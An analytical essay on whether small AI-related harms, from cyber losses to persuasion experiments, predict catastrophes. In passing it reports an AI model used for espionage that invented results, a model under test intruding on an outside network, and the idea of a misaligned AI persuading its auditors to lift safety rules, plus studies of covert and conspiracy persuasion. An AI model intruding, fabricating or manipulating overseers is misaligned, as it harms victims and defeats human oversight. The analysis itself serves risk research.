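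The best-known attack of this kind is NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukrainian tax software to at least 65 countries in 2017. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices. NotPetya ranks tenth, at $13 billion, and two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, rank highest at about $73 billion each. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* argues that NotPetya's fame has skewed people's understanding of the threat.

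A power law fitted to all 24 losses has an α of about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.1. The tail is heavier than in the other records, but the list is much less reliable. The only source for eight of the events is mi2g, a consultancy that critics at the time accused of spreading fear. Estimates of the losses from NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion. The list also includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a faulty software update rather than an attack.

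Johansmeyer calculates that 82% of the losses on the list fell between 1998 and 2004, and NotPetya is the only event since 2009 to have cost more than $10 billion. Anyone estimating how often such attacks happen has to decide whether the early period is still relevant.

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with more than one victim. They found over 150, most of them "kittens" costing less than $1 billion. They measured each event by the number of organisations that claimed, because insurance claims do not show the full economic loss. They found an α of 0.74, although a log-normal curve fitted about as well.

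The table compares their result with the others. The exponents for insurance claims and for the list of catastrophes are calculated from the published figures.

| What was measured | Period | Number | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities lost per breach | 2000–2008 | 956 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Financial loss per incident | 2008–2020 | 3,792 | below 1 |
| Loss per US insurance claim | 2019–2025 | 24,873 | about 0.8 |
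| Organisations hit per shared event | 2020–2024 | more than 150 | 0.74 |
| Financial loss per catastrophe | 1998–2024 | 24 | about 0.5 |

The agreement is impressive given that the records count such different things, but it does not establish how often a catastrophe will happen. Henderson and colleagues extended their curve to an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, a 2023 mass data theft that was the largest event in their claims. They estimate that such an event would cost roughly $200 billion and happen about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

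Their figure is an average of the waits implied by 10,000 resampled versions of the data, and a few versions with thin tails raise it. Starting from their four-year wait for another MOVEit, an α of 0.74 gives about 130 years instead. Johansmeyer's list, with an α of 0.5, gives about 18 years for a $200 billion event. No such event has ever happened, but even at one every 18 years, the highest of these rates, there would be a 22% chance of seeing none in 27 years. Henderson and colleagues also assume that an event with 100 times as many victims costs 100 times as much, which they cannot test with their claims data.

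On their curve, an attack as costly as NotPetya should happen once every 17 to 28 years, depending on whether MOVEit cost $2 billion or $1 billion. That rate fits the period since 2009 well, but not the whole list, which has ten attacks that costly in less than three decades.

Attacks from 2026 are hard to place on any of these curves. In April, attackers breached Canvas, an education platform, and claimed to have data on 275 million people. Stevenson reports that public filings had confirmed only about 18,400. If the attackers told the truth, only about one in 330 breaches in Maillart and Sornette's tail would be that large, but if the filings are complete, the breach is too small to be in the tail.

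Financial losses take even longer to establish. When Verizon analysed its claims, 60% of those from 2025 were still open. Companies are also becoming less sure whether they have been attacked. The German industry association Bitkom found that the share of firms able to confirm a successful attack with certainty fell from 87% to 67% in a year (Hinton, 2026, *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*). Bitkom had always published a single figure for national losses, but this year it gave a range of €211 billion to €270.8 billion.

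### The capability under the record

The loss record grows one year at a time, but AI systems can change greatly within months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks this change with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need.

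AISI's testers give each model a set of hacking problems in self-contained systems. They have timed experts on more than a third of the problems and estimated expert times for the rest. From the model's success rates, they work out how long a task, measured in expert time, it would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. To keep results comparable over the years, the testers limit how much text a model can process on each problem, so the results understate what it could do with a higher limit.

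In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. That second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

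At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost two years. Mythos Preview, announced about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of the problems rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its day. Six problems are also too few to measure the new time horizon precisely, and AISI's longest problem takes only 12 hours. AISI does not know whether the two models reflect a new trend or a one-time jump.

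Results grouped by difficulty show a similar trend. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on them a year later.

Real attacks require many such tasks in sequence, so AISI also built simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six. The later version also finished a second network, built around industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

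Going from three successes in ten attempts to six may require only a small improvement at each step. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% of the time to finish six. A model's success rate on whole attacks can therefore rise suddenly from almost nothing while its success rate on each step improves steadily.

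These networks were much easier targets than a well-run company's network. The models started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but does not know how it would perform against strong defences.

Such abilities soon spread beyond a few companies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the leading closed models with open-weight ones, which anybody can download, modify and run without the developer's supervision. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short problems and just under seven months earlier on the simulated networks. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

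If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, open models would catch up with them between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. But open models are already cheaper. A full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, which did not get as far.

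### Real attacks and a near miss

Attackers have begun to use these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also invented some results, including login details that did not work, so people still had to check its results. In July 2026 a model under test intruded on an outside network.

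Most attacks are still more ordinary. According to *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that recent state-backed attackers had relied mainly on known flaws rather than on autonomous AI. In a study of 602 organisations, IBM (2026) classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, but the study does not show how much of that was due to AI, since the attackers might have succeeded without it.

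In autumn 2026, intruders breached the US Air Force's main cloud platform. In November, Britain's welfare department took its online benefits and pensions services offline after a serious incident, disrupting access for millions of people. Investigators had not established the cause of the British incident by the end of the month, so it is too early to count it as evidence about AI.

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, but very little damage was recorded.

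TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

The damage probably stayed limited because researchers had reported the flaws to the developers, who released fixes quickly, and because large sites accepted some disruption while they protected themselves. Attackers may also have found the flaws hard to exploit on a large scale. If criminals had found them first, the same flaws could have exposed a large part of the web before anyone had a fix.

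As an early signal of catastrophe, the episode is mixed. AI helped to find serious flaws in software that most websites share, which makes a catastrophe look more likely, but defenders reacted within days, which makes it look less likely. A loss record would show almost none of this, because near misses cause so little damage.

### Present attacks or a break in scale

Many security professionals think talk of worst cases distracts from the attacks already happening. The National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large UK organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, wrote that AI had revealed old weaknesses rather than created them. Edwards and colleagues suggested that it might be more sensible to address small breaches, which are almost certain to happen, than rare ones that make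 headlines.

That advice is hard to justify if α is below 1, because preventing small breaches then removes little of the total harm. Small breaches are still the better target if they are much cheaper to prevent, or if the same precautions also stop large ones.

Other sceptics doubt that a cyber attack could cause a catastrophe. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons and points out that very few attacks have done physical damage. Its claim that no one has ever died from a cyber attack is out of date, because King's College Hospital in London has since linked a patient's death to delays caused by a ransomware attack in 2024.

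*Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) compares past blackouts and finds that those caused by cyber attacks were milder and easier to repair than people had feared. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that repair is easier because much of the harm can be reversed without sending crews to tens of thousands of damaged places, sometimes through debris, as they must be after a hurricane. This argument is strong for locked files but weaker for spoiled food, missed medical treatment or broken machinery.

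People who expect cyber attacks far larger than past ones rely mostly on scenarios. One from the insurance market Lloyd's of London describes an attack on the global financial system that costs $3.5 trillion over five years. Henderson and colleagues cite another study of six extreme scenarios, whose highest estimate was $35 billion, a hundredth as much. The reinsurer Swiss Re considers "extreme cyber accumulation", in which many policyholders suffer losses together, too large for private companies to bear (Hinton 2026, *Swiss Re*).

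Much of the disagreement is about why nobody has yet caused a catastrophe with a cyber attack. CSIS thinks that states capable of one hold back because they fear retaliation. If so, making these states more capable would change little, but cheap open-weight models could give similar abilities to groups with less to lose. Most criminals want money, though, and causing a national blackout is a poor way to get it. The main concern is people who want to cause destruction but have so far lacked the skill, and loss records don't show how many such people there are.

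Figures from 2025 and 2026 do not yet show a break in the trend. US data breaches fell by about 10% in the first half of 2026, according to the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse count that Stevenson cites. But by the end of September the US government had added 246 entries to its list of software flaws that attackers were exploiting, one more than in the whole of 2025. NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) reports a sharp rise in financial losses in New Zealand between July and September.

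Insurers are behaving as if the ordinary risk were under control. US claims rose by 20% in 2025, but the number of policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about a tenth. In early 2026, prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row (Hinton, 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). These prices mainly reflect competition and recent claims, so they are weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophic attack, which no insurer has ever had to pay for.

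A change in the tail could go undetected for years. If AI doubled the number of attacks of every size, insurers would notice quickly, and a catastrophe 100 times the size of MOVEit would become twice as likely. Suppose instead that the number of attacks above the threshold stayed the same, but AI helped intruders spread further, so that α fell from 0.74 to 0.60. If the tail contains 30 attacks a year, including one as large as MOVEit every four years, the same catastrophe would become nearly five times as likely. Yet even with 150 events in the tail before the change and 150 after, the two estimates of α would differ by only about 1.8 standard errors, less than the roughly 2 usually required for statistical significance. Henderson and colleagues needed five years of claims to find that many events of all sizes.

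Tests of AI systems therefore matter even for a hazard with so much loss data, because they can indicate that the old value of α may no longer apply, though they can't supply a new one. SaferAI's risk models are meant to connect test results with loss data, but they also depend on expert judgement about how attackers will use AI systems' capabilities.

### What AI does for defenders

The ability that helps an intruder find a flaw also helps the owner repair it. Defenders have some advantages, since they can examine their own code and systems freely, and the developers of a shared program can protect all its users with one repair. The PHP audits show how valuable this can be. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. It treats the period before open-weight models catch up as time to prepare, because companies with access to the best closed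 models can look for flaws before attackers have equally capable tools without safeguards.

Finding a software flaw protects users only after they install the fix. Verizon (2026) reported in May that exploited software flaws had become the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of breaches and overtaking stolen logins for the first time in the annual report's 19 years. The data came from 2025, before the latest AI models. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. If AI helps them exploit it sooner, organisations that update slowly could end up worse off even as the software improves.

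Defenders also have little time to respond once an intruder is inside. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to begin moving through a victim's systems, 65% faster than the year before. A defence that waits for a person to read an alert will often be too late, so some of the response has to be automatic.

But defenders can make a long attack much less likely to succeed by making each step slightly harder. In the simplified calculation for AISI's 32-step network, a model that succeeds at each step 98.4% of the time finishes 60% of its attempts. If monitoring and better access controls cut its chance at each step by five percentage points, it would finish only about 11%. This matters because the most damaging attacks tend to be long. The benefit would be smaller if the model could try again, so detecting and removing an intruder matters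 as much as slowing one down.

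## Persuasion: large effects in experiments, small effects in the field

Persuasion has no record of losses like the one for cyber attacks. Its harms are also hard to sort into severity bands, because deaths and dollars are poor measures of a changed opinion. In everyday cases, an AI system may persuade one person at a time to send money to a thief or believe something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

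In the worst cases, someone might use AI to swing an election and take control of a government. People might lose the shared beliefs they need to settle disputes or respond to an emergency. Or an AI system might recruit people to act for it, perhaps by persuading its supervisors to lift a restriction. Swinging an election takes only a small change in very many people, so the average effect of a conversation is useful evidence about that risk. It is poor evidence about recruitment, which takes a very large change in a few people.

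### Debaters, canvassers and conspiracy theories

Hackenburg's team compared AI systems with people who had good reason to be persuasive. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

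| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes in their careers. No individual in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI average.

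AI's lead came largely from the volume of information it delivered. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers then made AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater and compared it with debaters who had spent eight hours practising against the AI that beat them. AI's lead fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% range of −1.7 to 1.6. This practice had improved the debaters by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

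The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. Because the researchers limited length and speed together, they could not determine which matters more. Either way, the advantage depends on the other person continuing to read. Someone paid to take part will read several 300-word replies about public policy, but many voters would not.

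AI also did better at raising money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations also raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so measuring changes in people's opinions is a poor way to predict what they will do.

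False beliefs are about as easy to spread this way as to correct. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a language model argue for or against it. The first of their four studies used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o gave similar results. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards disbelief when the model argued against the theory, while only 7% moved that far towards belief when it argued in favour.

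A second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief in the conspiracy theories by 19.2 points, to below its starting level, but few people outside an experiment would receive a correction so promptly. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief by about two thirds and left the model nearly as good at arguing against the theories. This doesn't stop an operator who wants the model to mislead. When told to promote the theories, however, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them. Three rival models complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

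People were also more cautious about what they would tell others. Costello and colleagues asked participants in the last study to write a mock social media post and say whether they would share it. AI arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most nine points with any model, which could be due to chance. If this holds for real posts, AI could mislead many people without many of them spreading their new beliefs in public.

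### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

All these participants had agreed to a conversation on a subject that suited the experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups.

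For the next eight weeks, 1,422 users had a chatbot with a hidden instruction. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot was to argue briefly against the user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds about UBI.

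Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% range for the smaller shift is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert persuasion may have changed no votes or a few in every hundred.

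The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the users had encountered it. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings, but 40% of the users with the altered chatbot still never saw UBI mentioned.

Users who did receive the argument also moved very little. Velez and colleagues estimate the effect on them at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect also seems to have faded quickly, since the corresponding estimate was 0.14 for users who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey.

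Three factors roughly account for the tenfold gap. A passing mention had about 39% of the effect of an open conversation, about 49% of that effect remained by the time of the survey, and the hidden instruction got the argument to an extra 51% of users. Multiplying 0.36 by all three gives about 0.035. Limited reach explains only about a factor of two, so most of the gap comes from weak messages and fading. The split between those two is less certain because users with a recent opening were not a random group.

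The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it when the covert effect proved so small. The best indication of how long the larger effect might last comes from a side experiment, in which they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot biased in its favour. After three weeks, 60% of that chatbot's effect remained.

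### From one conversation to an electorate

The effect of a persuasion campaign on a whole population is roughly

change in the total = people reached × willingness to engage × effect per contact × persistence − counter-persuasion

where the first two terms and persistence are shares between 0 and 1. Most survey experiments measure the effect per contact under conditions that set these shares close to 1 and counter-persuasion to zero. Like the gap in biology between written tests and laboratory work, the difference between experiments and the field comes from the terms that the tests leave out.

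Suppose a company uses a popular chatbot to covertly persuade 20% of voters and shifts their vote by one percentage point, which shifts the overall vote by 0.2 points. A campaign that gets 1% of voters to have an open conversation and shifts their vote by 21 points has almost the same effect. In an electorate of ten million, either would change about 20,000 votes. Each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so either could reverse a result decided by less than 0.4 points.

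The campaign's main difficulty would be finding the 1%. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Elections and voting were the subject of about 0.51% of them, and only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

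When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders or any effect on donations. If the campaign's conversations took place that long before the vote and their effect faded as much, the 21 points would shrink to about three, and the change in the total would shrink to 0.03 points.

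AI makes persuasion only somewhat cheaper, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that changing one vote costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Changing 20,000 votes would then cost about $1 million to $1.5 million instead of $2 million. The saving is worthwhile, but a rival could make it too. If both sides reach the same voters with equally good systems, much of the effect cancels out. Power might then shift to the companies that build the systems and decide which positions the systems will argue for.

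The terms in the chain also affect one another. A chatbot that argues more forcefully may have a larger effect per contact but lose users. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, even though its remarks were brief. They did not use it significantly less during the trial, but the researchers were paying them for at least ten conversations a week.

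The difficulty of reaching an audience hardly limits an AI system that tries to influence its own supervisors. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned system could try to sway the people who audit it. There might be only a few auditors, and they already read the system's output as part of their job. The large effects in the experiments are therefore more relevant to this danger than the small effect in the field, although persuading a trained auditor to set aside a safety rule is very different from changing a stranger's view of a policy.

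### Why no large effect has appeared

Effects may be smaller in the field because persuasion does not scale from a conversation to a society. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive, since most people are not looking for a political discussion. If so, field effects should stay small even as models improve, and more exposure should add little.

The trial gives this some support. Users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for UBI had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. But even the users with the most openings averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of daily exposure.

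Another possibility is that the capability would work on a large scale but nobody has yet used it that way. If so, effects should jump when a company or campaign with a large audience does. The researchers deliberately limited the chatbot in the field experiment. It could mention UBI at most once per conversation, and they changed only its instructions, not its training. Simon describes an earlier study of more than 42,000 people in which training models to persuade increased their effect more than making them larger did, while personalising the arguments made little difference.

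A field trial of open persuasion could help distinguish between these explanations if participants were free to leave and were not paid to stay. Most people should leave or lose interest if persuasion does not scale, but enough should stay to make the average effect large if persuasion has simply not been used. Velez's trial cannot distinguish between them because everyone who encountered forceful persuasion was taking a paid survey.

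Large effects may also exist but be slow or hard to see. If they are slow, opinion should drift further with each month of use. Weekly surveys in the trial showed no such drift, which is evidence against a build-up within eight weeks but not over several years. Longer exposure might matter most where people become attached to an AI. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) describes long-term AISI studies in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Such attachment might make people easier to persuade, but users who trusted Velez's chatbot did not change their views significantly more than users who distrusted it.

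An effect of 0.2 points would also be almost impossible to see in public opinion. Detecting it by comparing two ordinary polls would take about half a million respondents in each. It would not be visible in election results either, because other influences change them by far more. A lack of visible damage is therefore good evidence against shifts of many points, but not against small shifts that could decide a close vote.

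Effects could also be concentrated in a few people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that on the most serious subjects, including terrorism, even a low success rate matters, and that tests of average persuasion can miss it. Suppose a trial had 1,422 users, as many as had the covertly persuasive chatbot, and researchers found that the AI had recruited none of them to do something dangerous. They could rule out only rates above about one in 470. Among 100 million users, a rate just below that would mean more than 200,000 recruits. The true figure is presumably far lower, but a trial of this size could not show that.

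### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it

AI companies have drawn different conclusions. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyber attack, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, but removed it in April 2025. Under the revised framework, the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable and severe. The harm must also require advanced AI and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

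OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Its explanation refers to the framework's definition of severe harm. A stolen election need not cause deaths or losses on the scale that definition requires. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable would also tend to exclude a gradual loss of shared beliefs.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will still handle it through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures address present misuse, but OpenAI no longer treats any level of persuasive ability as a reason to hold up a model's release. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change.

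Five months later Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own list. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the threshold covers models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. It presents the addition as a practical application of the company's research on manipulation. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for harmful manipulation (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

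*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine such studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told AI systems to manipulate participants, for example in simulated investment decisions or choices of dietary supplements. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a single score for manipulative ability would be misleading. The systems were least effective on health. King warns that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

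Google and OpenAI disagree less than their lists suggest. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the manipulation threshold exploratory. It argues against security measures that would slow innovation substantially, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also relies on society for much of the remedy, but handles persuasion under its ordinary rules. The advantage of Google's approach is that somebody keeps measuring the capability, which would matter if the capability were merely unused or its effects were hard to see.

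Testing a model before release still reveals little about how its owner will use it. A company with a popular chatbot controls how many people an argument reaches, and it could add a hidden political instruction after testing ended. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect this by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time, since covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors would need accounts with different histories and political views. The chatbot in the trial argued for UBI with some users and against it with others, so an auditor who pooled its answers might have found no overall bias.

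## Where extrapolation from small harms fails

Cyber loss records, laboratory trials and persuasion experiments all measure small harms. To draw conclusions about large ones from this evidence, analysts need the continuity assumption, which can fail in at least six ways. Most make a catastrophe look less likely than it is. One makes it look more likely, and researchers dispute whether another has any effect.

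### When each case causes more than one other

Suppose each person who catches a disease passes it to R others on average. One case leads to R cases in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the cases add up to 1/(1−R), the expected size of an outbreak. That is two cases when R is 0.5, ten when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the sum has no limit. Some outbreaks still die out by chance, but the rest grow until they run short of people to infect.

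A small change in R can therefore cause an enormous change in harm. In a standard model where cases infect others at random, an outbreak that starts from a single case averages ten cases when R is 0.9. When R is 1.1, the outbreak has about an 18% chance of taking off. If it does and nobody intervenes, it infects about 18% of the population, or 1.8 million people in a country of ten million.

The outbreaks that die out give almost no hint of this. In the same model, when a disease has an R of 1.1, the outbreaks that die out average about 11 cases and have the same distribution of sizes as outbreaks of a disease with an R of 0.91. If the disease with an R of 1.1 were introduced ten separate times, there is a 14% chance that all ten outbreaks would die out, and an analyst who saw only those outbreaks might wrongly conclude that the disease could not sustain itself. Contact tracing would not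 correct the mistake if investigators traced only outbreaks that had ended, because the cases in those outbreaks must have caused fewer than one new case each on average.

The average size of outbreaks gives a better warning, because it grows tenfold as R rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Health officials could notice this growth if a virus adapted to people gradually. They would get no such warning if somebody released a virus with an R already well above 1, which is the main fear about biological misuse.

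Some AI systems might also have such a threshold. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a toy model in which a system stays close to a safe state as long as a control parameter, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system, remains below a critical value. Above that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. Losses are close to zero below the threshold and very large above it, so the chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance of crossing it.

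Suppose the parameter varies from year to year along a bell curve, and its average is three standard deviations below the threshold. The chance of crossing is 0.13% a year. If the average moves one standard deviation closer, the chance rises about 17-fold, to 2.3%. Yet nearly 80% of decades would pass without loss, so a decade's record would probably look the same as before.

Perrier recommends finding such parameters and keeping them well away from the threshold, but doesn't say what they would be in a real AI system. The worked example also violates the main theorem's assumption that damage is greatest just past the threshold. In the example, damage is smallest there and grows with distance. The model helps explain how a clean record can mislead, but it can't be used to make forecasts.

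### Dragon kings

Researchers have looked for signs of a second regime in the records of many natural and social systems. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) calls extreme events "dragon-kings" when they do not fit the power law that smaller events follow. The "king" refers to monarchs who are far richer than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would predict. Under a power law, a catastrophe is a small event that kept growing, whereas a dragon-king also involves an amplifying mechanism that is not fully active in smaller events.

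*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) collects examples in which the amplifying mechanism is a tighter connection between the parts of a system. In one experiment, nine rats received low doses of a drug that causes seizures, and the sizes of their seizures followed a power law. In another 19 rats, which received the highest dose they could tolerate, seizure sizes also followed a power law, except for an additional group of very large seizures.

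A computer model of sliding blocks joined by springs behaves in a similar way. When one block slips, it can pull its neighbours along, which produces cascades of many sizes. As the springs stiffen, the cascades grow, and eventually the whole system slips at once far more often than the smaller cascades would suggest. Anyone relying on data collected while the springs were soft would underestimate the largest events.

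The equivalent of stiffer springs in cyber security would be greater dependence on the same software, cloud provider or AI model. An analyst could look for this by mapping which organisations rely on which systems. Past losses would be a poor guide, because most would date from when the connections were weaker.

There is stronger evidence that dragon-kings exist than that anyone can predict them. Identifying an outlier afterwards is much easier than spotting what is about to trigger one. *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) presents a simple test for departures from a power law and applies it to natural disasters, financial crashes and spikes in electricity prices. It concludes that genuine outliers exist, although not every point that departs from the power law is one. It describes Sornette's claim that dragon-kings may be easier to predict than other events as controversial.

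Forecasters can partly predict when electricity prices will spike if they know in advance about limits on generating capacity, although most markets did not give every trader that information. The useful data described the condition of the system rather than the size of earlier spikes. Sornette and Ouillon themselves call the field delicate and difficult, because extreme events are scarce.

### People with other aims

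Small and large events can also come from different people. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 cyber attacks a year that cost more than $1 million, and the losses they cause have a tail exponent α of 1.5. Saboteurs carry out only one such attack a year, but their α is 0.5 because they try to do as much damage as possible.

| Damage greater than | Criminal attacks a year | Sabotage attacks a year |
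|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| $100 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| $1 billion | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| $100 billion | 0.00003 | 0.003 |

Saboteurs carry out one attack in a thousand, but half of those above $1 billion and 99% of those above $100 billion. Ten years of data would contain about 11 attacks above $100 million, only one of them sabotage. An analyst who fitted a single curve to all the data would probably not notice that saboteurs form a separate group. Police who halved the number of criminal attacks would nearly halve the total number of attacks but barely reduce the chance of a $100 billion loss.

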